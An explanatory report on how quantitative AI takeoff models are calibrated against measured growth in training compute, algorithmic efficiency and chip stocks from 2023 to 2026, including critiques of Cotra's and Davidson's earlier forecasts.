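# Calibrating AI takeoff models to data from 2023 to 2026

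## What a takeoff model takes in and what it predicts

Takeoff is the period in which AI progress speeds up because AI does a growing share of AI research. An AI takeoff model is a quantitative model that predicts when AI will automate AI research and how fast AI capabilities will grow afterwards. Most early writing about takeoff speed consisted of qualitative arguments and rough calculations. A model turns the same arguments into equations with named inputs, so someone who disagrees with an input can change it and see how much the prediction changes.

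Many of those numbers started as guesses. Some still are, but others are now based on data. Modelers therefore now repeatedly calibrate their models, which means setting the parameters so that a model's output matches observed data.

The output is a set of dates and durations, usually with wide margins. Modelers get the margins from Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times and each time drawing a new value for every uncertain parameter from the range they find plausible. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) simulated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. The median was 2.9 years, but the transition took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

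### The causal loop

AI research uses up two things. One is labor: people who write code, choose experiments and interpret the results. The other is R&D compute, the computing power that a lab spends on experiments. Together they yield better algorithms, and with better algorithms a lab needs less training compute to reach the same capability. Modelers call this gain software efficiency, or algorithmic efficiency. The loop then runs as follows:

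- research labor and R&D compute produce software efficiency
- software efficiency × training compute = effective compute
- effective compute sets capability
- capability adds research labor

The last step feeds back into the first. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the forecaster Eli Lifland similarly describes AIs getting more capable and so doing research faster, which makes them more capable still.

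A closed loop does not necessarily run away. Each further gain in efficiency may take more research than the last, and extra labor helps less and less when experiments have to wait for chips. Some modelers leave the feedback out altogether. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute and on how advanced the algorithms already are. Without a labor term, AI cannot speed up research by doing it. The paper defends this choice as a simplification, and as plausible if compute is the main bottleneck. Because the assumption rules out a runaway driven by software alone, the model's forecasts are not evidence against one.

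Effective compute links the parts of the loop. Davidson defines it as software multiplied by physical compute. For example, one FLOP (a single arithmetic operation) with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. If a lab trains a model on ten times the physical compute of its predecessor, with algorithms that need only a quarter as much compute for the same result, effective compute grows 40-fold, or 1.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

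The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pointed out in August 2026 that "the same result" in this definition has no meaning until someone picks a measure of capability. The group uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. It treats the ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points. The group put the frontier at 161 points that month, rising by 15 a year. It also called the idea of a single number for training compute that determines capability "increasingly fraught". In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI acknowledges that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension, although an improvement may help more at one scale of training than at another, and that the framework leaves out the supply and quality of data.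 Modelers accept these limitations because effective compute lets them measure hardware and algorithmic progress on the same scale.

### The milestones

Three milestones recur in recent forecasts. All three come from the AI Futures Project.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the Automated Coder (AC) milestone as the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more technical definition, in which the AI is added to a present-day project and all human coders are removed. The AI qualifies if it uses at most 5% of the project's compute and the project moves as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. Because the comparison is with humans working without AI, AC is a lower bar than the phrase "full automation of coding" suggests.

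A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must also have research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Under the 2025 definition, a SAR must also qualify as an AC and has a compute budget equal to 1% of the company's.

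Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work, not just AI research. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the present-day United States. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI-relevant compute, but not all of them at once. The AI Futures Project warns that its modeling of the step from AI research ability to general ability is very rough.

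Forecast dates for these milestones are not directly comparable. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected SAR to arrive in 2027, but their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Small changes in wording can make a much larger difference. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans in every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations.

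Older milestones cause the same problem. The group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, used a "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a project would be if all its coders were as good as its best one, worked 30 times faster and were each copied 30 times. This is harder to reach than AC, so a forecaster who switches from it to AC gets an earlier date even if their views haven't changed. Davidson distinguishes AI that can *perform* a task from AI that can *automate* it, which also requires enough chips to run all the copies.

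Forecasts also differ in the conditions they assume. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. The project publishes both the dates its model produces and its forecasters' own estimates, which adjust for what the model leaves out.

### How three models fill in the loop

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model around the largest training run in the world. Effective compute in that run is the product of software quality, chip performance per dollar and dollars spent. Human investment raises all three, and so does AI as it takes over tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy, though the tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the gains from automating the others. Davidson bases the capability requirement on the human brain, using a distribution over the compute needed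 to train human-level AI from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. He then estimates how much less compute would be enough for AI that performs only 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess for this "effective FLOP gap" is a factor of 10,000, with anything from 10 to 100 million plausible, and he describes the evidence as weak. He interpolates the requirements for the levels in between, as he explains in a summary post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*.

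Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) covers the whole economy. One module turns investment into effective compute, a second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and a third turns automation into output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Training compute and the compute for running models together determine which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. The requirement for full automation comes from the same brain-based method that Davidson used. GATE calculates investment in AI, whereas other modelers feed it in as a forecast. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest in chips, factories and research to maximize the present value of consumption. In the basic version, the planner has perfect foresight, which real investors lack. Epoch AI offers an optional module for uncertainty, which it expects to make investment and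 automation more moderate.

The AI Futures Model is narrower but more detailed within its scope. It follows one leading AI project and does not model the wider economy. It splits research labor into coding, which lets the project run experiments faster, and research taste, which makes each experiment more valuable. The simulation uses the same formulas from today to AC, then to SAR and on towards superintelligence, but different terms dominate at different times. After AC, further gains in coding matter less and less because experiment compute runs short, and the pace depends mostly on how quickly the AIs' research taste improves. The model leaves out the automation of hardware research, which Davidson includes, so its authors make their own takeoff forecasts slightly faster than the model's to compensate.

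The AI Futures Project also stopped using the brain to estimate the compute requirement, arguing in 2025 that benchmark trends had become better evidence. An anchor here is an observed trend that fixes how much capability a milestone requires. The group's original anchor was the time horizon, which is measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In August 2026 the group added two anchors, coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers) and the revenue of the leading AI company.

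Extrapolating a trend line is an improvement on comparing chips with neurons because the trend has data points, but someone must still guess where on the line the milestone sits. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, wondered in 2025 whether a time horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough for AC, or whether AC would take a horizon of 100 years.

### Distance divided by speed

Underneath the simulations lies one division:

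years to a milestone = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ log₁₀(annual growth multiple of effective compute)

If the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, Davidson's best guess, and effective compute grows about 3.2-fold (0.5 orders of magnitude) a year, takeoff lasts 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years. At the same growth rate, takeoff lasts 2 years if the gap is 1 order of magnitude and 16 years if it is 8, the two ends of his plausible range.

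The annual growth multiple for effective compute is the product of the multiples for training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.5-fold, effective compute grows 10-fold, or one order of magnitude, and a gap of four orders of magnitude takes four years to close. Adding the two multiples by mistake gives 6.5 and an answer of nearly five years. Another easy mistake is to multiply by software progress when the growth rate already includes it.

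The formula assumes a constant speed, so it ignores the feedback from automation. In a toy case where the speed starts at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year and doubles after each order of magnitude crossed, the four steps take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years. The total is 3.75 years, compared with 8 from the formula. Davidson's best-guess takeoff lengthened from 8 years to about 12 when he modeled human investment and its bottlenecks more carefully, then fell to about 5 when he added AI automation.

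Feedback also distorts the speed that goes into the formula, because once AI contributes to research, observed growth already includes some of its help. The AI Futures Project corrected its code for this in August 2026. The earlier version treated the current rate of progress as if humans alone had produced it, so it understated how much growth in effective compute had produced each observed gain in capability. This would have made the model predict AC too early.

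### Three kinds of parameter

The AI Futures Project wrote that only some of the parameter values in its 2025 model rest on empirical data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. If anchors are counted separately, there are three kinds of parameters: anchors, values based on data, and guesses. A recalibration goes through each kind in turn.

| Kind | Parameters | Source of the value | What new data can do |
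|---|---|---|---|
| Measured directly | Growth of training compute; gains in algorithmic efficiency at a fixed benchmark score; time horizons and their doubling time; ECI scores; company revenue | Published figures, tests and outside estimates | Replace the old value |
| Inferred through an anchor | Effective compute required for AC; share of coding tasks that AI can do at each capability level | A measured trend, extended to the level that a modeler assigns to the milestone | Refit the trend and recompute |
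| Set by judgment | Time horizon, uplift or revenue that corresponds to AC; whether successive doublings of time horizon get easier; size of the effective FLOP gap; rate at which research taste improves; returns to research | Analogy, small surveys and opinion | Narrow the range, at best |

Some inputs mix measurement and judgment. Present-day coding uplift ought to be a measurement, but the figures available to Kokotajlo in August 2026 ranged from 1.04x in a METR study to 4x in a survey of Anthropic's staff, so he used his judgment to settle on 2x.

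Some of the judgments also affect the forecast much more than others. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) singles out the parameter in the AI Futures Model that controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. Changing it alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049, and METR's researcher suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the value. The uplift anchor affects the date much less. Kokotajlo puts the uplift at AC at 20x, while the full model gives 32x in the median case. If uplift minus one starts at 1 and doubles every five months, as he estimates, uplift reaches 20x after 4.2 doublings and 32x after 5.0, a difference of less than four months.

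## Where the forecasts of 2020 to 2023 went wrong

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020 and Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which built on it, both assumed that effective compute would grow far more slowly than it did. In 2025, John Crox recalibrated Davidson's model in the simplest way, by keeping its equations and replacing its inputs. He compared the growth rates Davidson had assumed with those Epoch AI had since measured, and most of his findings also apply to Cotra's report.

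### The old inputs and the measured ones

Cotra tried to estimate when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. She split the problem into how much training compute this would take with the algorithms of 2020, and how fast developers would approach that amount. Nobody had data on the compute required, so she took a weighted average of several guesses from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, or the computation all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had needed roughly 10²³ FLOP. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts the remaining gap at about 12 orders of magnitude.

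*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) sets out the three growth rates behind the speed of Cotra's forecast. Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until 2040. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) a year, so the three yearly growth factors are 1.32, 1.41 and 1.22 to 1.41. Their product is 2.3 to 2.6 a year.

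Davidson's report, like Cotra's, came from the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. It assumes that developers reach human-level AI by improving and scaling up existing methods. Davidson initially set the share of world output spent on chips to grow 19% a year, the share of chips used for training to grow 55%, and world output to grow 3%. Together, these rates make spending on training chips grow 1.9x a year. With software improving about 1.3x a year and hardware improving very slowly, Crox put the total at about 2.5x a year.

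| Yearly multiple | Cotra | Davidson | Measured by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, for a run of fixed length | 1.4x | 1.9x | about 1.8x |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3x | slow growth | 1.35x to 1.6x |
| Training run length | left out | left out | 1.4x |
| Physical compute | 1.9x | about 1.9x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2x to 1.4x | about 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 2.3x to 2.6x | about 2.5x | 10.7x |

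Developers' measured spending on the largest run has grown about 2.5x a year, but part of that growth comes from longer runs, which cost more because they tie up the chips for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, which leaves about 1.8x for everything else. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.4 would therefore count the longer runs twice. The growth in training time also has a foreseeable end, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Epoch AI expected frontier models to reach that limit around 2027.

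Cotra also applied her low growth rate for spending to a starting point that was too high. Hadshar notes that by 2023 the most expensive run had cost less than a tenth of the $1 billion Cotra had assumed for 2025.

Epoch AI's headline figure for the growth of physical compute was 4x to 5x a year, higher than the figure in the table, so Crox used a total of about 12x. The 10.7x comes from Alexander, who compares it with an expected 3.6x. The 3.6x is hard to reconcile with the inputs above. It may be a mistake, since Alexander gives the same figure for the measured growth of physical compute.

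### What the error costs in years

Dividing the 12 orders of magnitude by each speed gives the time needed to cross them, here counted from 2020.

| Case | Yearly multiple | Orders of magnitude a year | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old inputs, as listed above | 2.5x | 0.40 | 30.2 | 2050 |
| Alexander's figure for the old inputs | 3.6x | 0.56 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 4.7x | 0.67 | 17.9 | 2038 |
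| Only algorithmic efficiency corrected | 5.7x | 0.76 | 15.9 | 2036 |
| Both corrected | 10.7x | 1.03 | 11.7 | 2032 |

The first row gives 2050, which was Cotra's median. The match is partly luck, because her growth rates changed over time, but it is another reason to summarize the old models' assumptions as 2.5x rather than 3.6x.

Alexander writes that correcting the value for algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. He is right if the old total was 3.6x, because the correction shortens the time to the crossing from 21.6 years to about 13. If the old total was 2.5x, the corrected forecast is still four years late. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithmic progress accounts for a little under three fifths of the error in speed, and physical compute accounts for the rest.

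The constant 10.7x is too high over a dozen years because it includes growth in run length. If that growth stops in 2027, the multiple falls to about 7.6x and the crossing takes 12.4 years.

### Six image classifiers

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress rested mostly on one study, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown rebuilt six leading image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it matched the earliest, AlexNet, on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less training compute than AlexNet had. The six results fit a trend in which the compute required halves every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year, already well short of 3x.

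Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would be slower still, and lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years. She reasoned that image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score that large groups of researchers can optimize directly, but that they cannot do this for transformative AI because nobody has trained such a system. Progress might also have to come separately in vision, language and motor control.

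The adjustment went in the wrong direction, although the argument for it was sensible. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten depending on the task. On an easy task, researchers have already made the simplest improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, while the frontier of AI still had plenty of room for improvement. If Cotra had used the 16 months unadjusted, her total would have been about 3.2x and the crossing would have taken about 24 years. Her adjustment therefore added roughly six years, and the choice of study added another eight.

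She did warn readers that she had spent less time on this than on any of the other three main components of her model. She also had few alternatives in 2020. The only other systematic study she knew of mostly predated deep learning, and its halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months, according to the summary she relied on.

Davidson had less of an excuse. Hadshar mentions an Epoch AI analysis of algorithmic progress from December 2022, before Davidson's report came out, that estimated a halving time of nine months, or 2.5x a year. Recent estimates are around 3x to 4x a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

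### Crox's rerun

Alexander reports that Davidson's model, which had a median of 2043, gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. The rerun was more complicated than this account suggests, which affects what one can conclude from it.

Crox started from the online version of the model, with a date of about 2040 for full automation of the economy. The model turns growth in research inputs into growth in software efficiency through an exponent, the returns to research, which Davidson had set at 1.25. To get software progress of 3x a year, Crox kept that value and raised the growth of inputs from 18% a year to 140%, since 2.4^1.25 ≈ 3. Raising the exponent instead would have fit the past data equally well, but it would have changed the predicted takeoff, because each later contribution from AI researchers would have counted for more.

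Changing only the growth rates moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. The shift is smaller than simple division would give, partly because the model already included faster progress before 2040 from investment and AI help with research.

The rest of the shift came from lowering the compute requirement for full automation. Davidson's model set it at 10³⁶ FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and he estimated their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 20% automation takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. Going from 1% to 2.5% accounts for about 0.6 of those six orders of magnitude, leaving 5.4 between the late 2024 systems and full automation. This puts the requirement at 10²⁷ × 10^5.4, or about 2.5 ×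 10³² FLOP, and Crox entered 2 × 10³².

This change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. The 2030 date that people quote is an average over three scenarios Crox worked out in a spreadsheet, with full automation in 2026, 2027 to 2028, and 2035.

Measured growth rates account for roughly half of the revision. The other half depends on the 2.5%, which Crox admitted is hard to ground in evidence (he considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable), and on Davidson's guess at the size of the gap.

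### Early critics and Cotra's own revisions

The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed early that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, the weak input, came from a single paper about image classifiers. He mentioned this almost in passing, adding that she had spent her time on the wrong things. His main complaint was that Biological Anchors amounted to assuming that Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, would continue. If it does, enough compute for AI eventually arrives under nearly any requirement. Alexander thinks this objection failed, because the growth that mattered came well before any end to Moore's Law.

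Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had two more years of data than Cotra and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also made the more general criticism that she entered the price and efficiency trends as single fixed values, which left out her uncertainty about them and made the spread of dates too narrow. Cotra's best-guess inputs gave about an 8% chance that the required compute would be available by 2030.

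Cotra revised her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. The hardware changes that Hadshar lists mostly affect the starting point. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used for reference, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental prices she had assumed, and training runs used about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together these changes amount to about one order of magnitude, or two and a half years at the old growth rate. Cotra attributed most of her update to further thought and discussion. The revision improved her date but did not fix her worst input, the halving time for algorithms, which was still 2 to 3.5 years in Hadshar's comparison a year later.

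In January 2026, Cotra again underestimated the pace of progress, this time on a different measure. She forecast that the longest time horizon, at 50% success on software tasks, would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and she added some in case the recent speed-up was real. A month later METR, where she now works, estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours but left her probability that AI research would be fully automated in 2026 at 10%.

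### Agreement is weak confirmation

Alexander thinks Cotra's model was sound but that one bad estimate was enough to ruin its conclusion. A good deal of evidence supports his view of the model. Cotra expected AI to improve mainly through more compute, and it did. She treated better algorithms as a multiplier on that compute, and the multiplier turned out to be measurable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, her report's best-known critic, had expected a new paradigm to make such calculations irrelevant. Alexander, writing in February 2026, sees no shift of that size, although he grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did.

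The second half is harder to accept, and the forecasting tournament that Hadshar analyzed gives another reason to doubt it. In 2022, about 30 superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, estimated several of Cotra's inputs. They estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every 1.6 years, which is closer to the measured value than Cotra's estimate, though theirs covered only image classification. But they expected spending on the largest training run to be $35 million in 2024 and to double only every 8.4 years after that. With their answers as inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090. Their spending estimates account for most of the delay, so errors in more than one input can throw off the model's forecast.

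Alexander argues that the corrected model is sound because its date of 2030 matches what people in the field now expect. This is weak evidence, because full automation has not happened and the match is only with other forecasts. Many of those forecasters look at the same Epoch AI trends and think in terms of the same models, so their agreement means less than if they had reached their dates independently. Crox also chose his 2.5% when short timelines were already popular, and a different choice within his own range would have moved the date.

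The measured growth rates show only how fast the inputs grew. They can't show how much effective compute full automation requires, because they are equally consistent with a requirement of 10³² or 10³⁶ FLOP. The requirement matters less than it used to, though. If effective compute grows 2.5x a year, each order of magnitude of error in the requirement moves the date of full automation by two and a half years, compared with about one year if it grows 10.7x.

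A better test is to check the model's predictions for particular years. Crox's most aggressive scenario assumes that AI could already automate 10% of research tasks in 2024 and that growth does not slow. In that scenario, AI can automate every task by the end of 2026, but no system was close to that in early December 2026. In his central scenario, full automation arrives by the end of 2028.

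## Setting the growth of computing power

Crox corrected the growth of physical compute in Davidson's model using only the growth rate of the largest training runs. A takeoff model also depends on how much computing power a lab has in total and how much of it goes to experiments. These quantities have grown at different rates, so a modeler who uses one rate for all of them will get part of the causal loop wrong.

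### Training runs, stocks and experiments

| Quantity | Unit | Where it enters a takeoff model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training run | FLOP | Multiplied by software efficiency, it gives effective compute, which sets capability |
| A lab's total stock of computing power | H100-equivalents | It limits the other two, and the number of AI copies that can work at once |
| R&D compute | Part of the stock | Together with labor, it produces software efficiency |

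An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Training runs are measured in total operations (FLOP) and chip stocks in operations per second, so converting between them requires a duration and a utilization rate, the fraction of peak speed that a lab achieves in practice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025 at about 1.74 million H100e. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 30% utilization this stock would do about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, or about 3% of that annual total.

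Most computing power goes to uses other than final training runs. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve users and half for R&D, and final training runs are a small part of the R&D half. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put their share of R&D compute spending at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, when the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute. The shares for two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computation than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Epoch AI counts final runs as part of R&D compute, so a modeler who wants experiments alone has to subtract them.

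R&D compute can grow much more slowly than a company's total stock of compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites projections that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Spending would then grow 1.8x, and R&D compute about 2.7x after allowing for cheaper computation, in a year when OpenAI's total stock more than quadrupled. The 2.7x is rough because the projections come from press reports. But a model that assumes compute for experiments grows 5x a year because compute for training runs does probably overestimates software progress.

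Training compute also limits how quickly a lab benefits from its own research, because better algorithms don't help until the lab has trained a model with them. The AI Futures Project has therefore explicitly simulated the leading lab's training run since August 2026, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its model.

### The latest growth rates

Most of the current figures are in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on November 5. The table adds figures from Epoch AI's more detailed analyses.

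| Quantity | Yearly growth | Years | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in frontier training runs | 5x | since 2020 | 90% interval 4x to 6x |
| Cost of frontier training runs | 3.5x | not stated | no interval |
| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4x | since 2020 | 90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | 2023 to 2025 | 90% interval 1.36x to 1.66x |
| OpenAI's total stock | about 4x | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 2025 level may be 28% lower or 25% higher |
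| World stock | about 3x | 2025 | no interval |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5x | since 2024 | no interval |
| Compute spending, Anthropic | 4x | 2023 to 2026 | no interval |
| Compute spending, OpenAI | 3x | not stated | no interval |

The spending rates come from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Multiplying the growth in spending by the growth in performance per dollar gives the growth in computing power. For OpenAI, this is 3 × 1.49 ≈ 4.5x a year, close to the measured growth of its stock of computing power.

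The 1.49x figure is an average over an uneven period. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Fitting only the recent data would treat the gains from one product cycle as a permanent trend. The figure is also for chip purchases, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and rental prices per chip-hour rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May. The compute a lab gets per dollar therefore probably grew less that year than the trend implies.

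Chip sales are the only series in the table with a clear slowdown. They grew roughly 6x in 2023, during the rush to buy H100s after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### Estimating what labs do not publish

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of AI models, describes three ways to estimate training compute, of which the preferred one is counting operations. Processing one token (a word or piece of a word) takes about two operations per model parameter, and learning from it takes another four, so training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. If the lab has not published those numbers, it may be possible to estimate compute from the hardware used and the training time. For example, OpenAI reported that training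 ImageGPT, an early image model, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. A V100 performs up to 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so at an assumed utilization of 30%, training took 8.1 × 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP).

When a lab publishes neither, Epoch AI can still estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute that matches the unknown model's scores. It used this method to estimate 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The method assumes that the unknown model is about as efficient as the others, so if the lab had found better algorithms, the estimate would be too high. Anyone who then used the estimate to measure algorithmic efficiency would miss the improvement, so Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out of any study of how compute affects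 scores.

Epoch AI grades its estimates by their 90% intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reports about the model's hardware and training time.

Epoch AI has little data on closed models released after early 2025. If the compute estimate for the final model is off by a factor of 31, an annual growth rate calculated from two endpoints is off by a factor of 1.8 when they are six years apart, and by 5.6 when they are two years apart. A trend fitted to many models is less sensitive to such an error, but the interval of 4x to 6x a year still describes the average since 2020 much better than it describes 2026.

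The trend also follows the largest runs, which did not always produce the best models. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had found that extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model worked better. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, or growth of under 1.6x a year. At 5x a year, they would have used 56 times as much. Someone who calibrates a takeoff model to the capabilities of leading systems but assumes 5x growth in their compute will attribute gains to hardware that came from algorithms. Epoch AI expected larger runs to return and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

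Stocks of chips are easier to estimate for recent years. OpenAI disclosed data center capacity of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts at the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI converted these figures into numbers of chips. We can check the result against the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025, which would rent about 900,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour. That is consistent with a stock that grew from about 390,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents over the year. This stock excludes chips that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers. Those chips might add 25% to the total, but OpenAI could not have moved them to research.

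### Why training runs will stop getting longer

Growth in the cost of a run multiplied by growth in computation per dollar gives 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2x a year, close to the measured 5x. Dividing the growth in cost by the 1.4x growth in run length leaves 2.5x for spending on a run of fixed length. In orders of magnitude a year, the three components are:

- spending at fixed run length, 0.40
- chip performance per dollar, 0.17
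- run length, 0.15

On these figures, longer training runs account for a fifth of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI, using a longer period, estimates about a third since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year, or to 2.9x if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

Training runs will stop getting longer because a lab that waits can start with better chips and algorithms. Suppose a lab wants the best possible model by a fixed date and can't change its hardware or algorithms once training starts. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the run's length, L years, but starting L years before the deadline multiplies the effectiveness of that computation by e^(−gL), where g is the combined rate of improvement in hardware and algorithms. The product L × e^(−gL) is largest when L = 1/g. If algorithms improve 3x a year and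 hardware 1.35x, g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

That matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The 2027 date for reaching the limit has an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster algorithmic progress would lower the limit.

### Projecting a slowdown

Even with run length fixed, the leading labs can't outgrow the rest of the industry indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as world supply.

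The world supply of computing power depends on capital. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. With chips improving 1.49x a year, this makes supply grow 2.5x a year, which matches the measured growth in chip sales. For the labs to keep growing 4x a year once their share of world supply had peaked, annual AI investment would have to grow about 2.7x a year. Investment is approaching $1 trillion in 2026. If it were still $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to pass $7 trillion in 2029, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

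Opinions differ on how soon capital will run short. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five large cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, so further growth would depend more on outside money. In August it used Anthropic's case to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier labs. Even if investment stopped growing, the world's stock of compute would continue to grow. If the stock has just tripled and the same amount of compute is added in each later year, it grows 1.67x the next year and 1.4x the year after, before counting any improvement in chips.

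Electricity supply and construction times limit the growth of computing power more predictably over the next few years. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so most of the large sites that can open by 2028 are already under way. OpenAI internally forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its electrical capacity would grow 2.5x a year, down from 3x. If chips also keep using less energy per operation, its computing power would grow about 3.4x a year.

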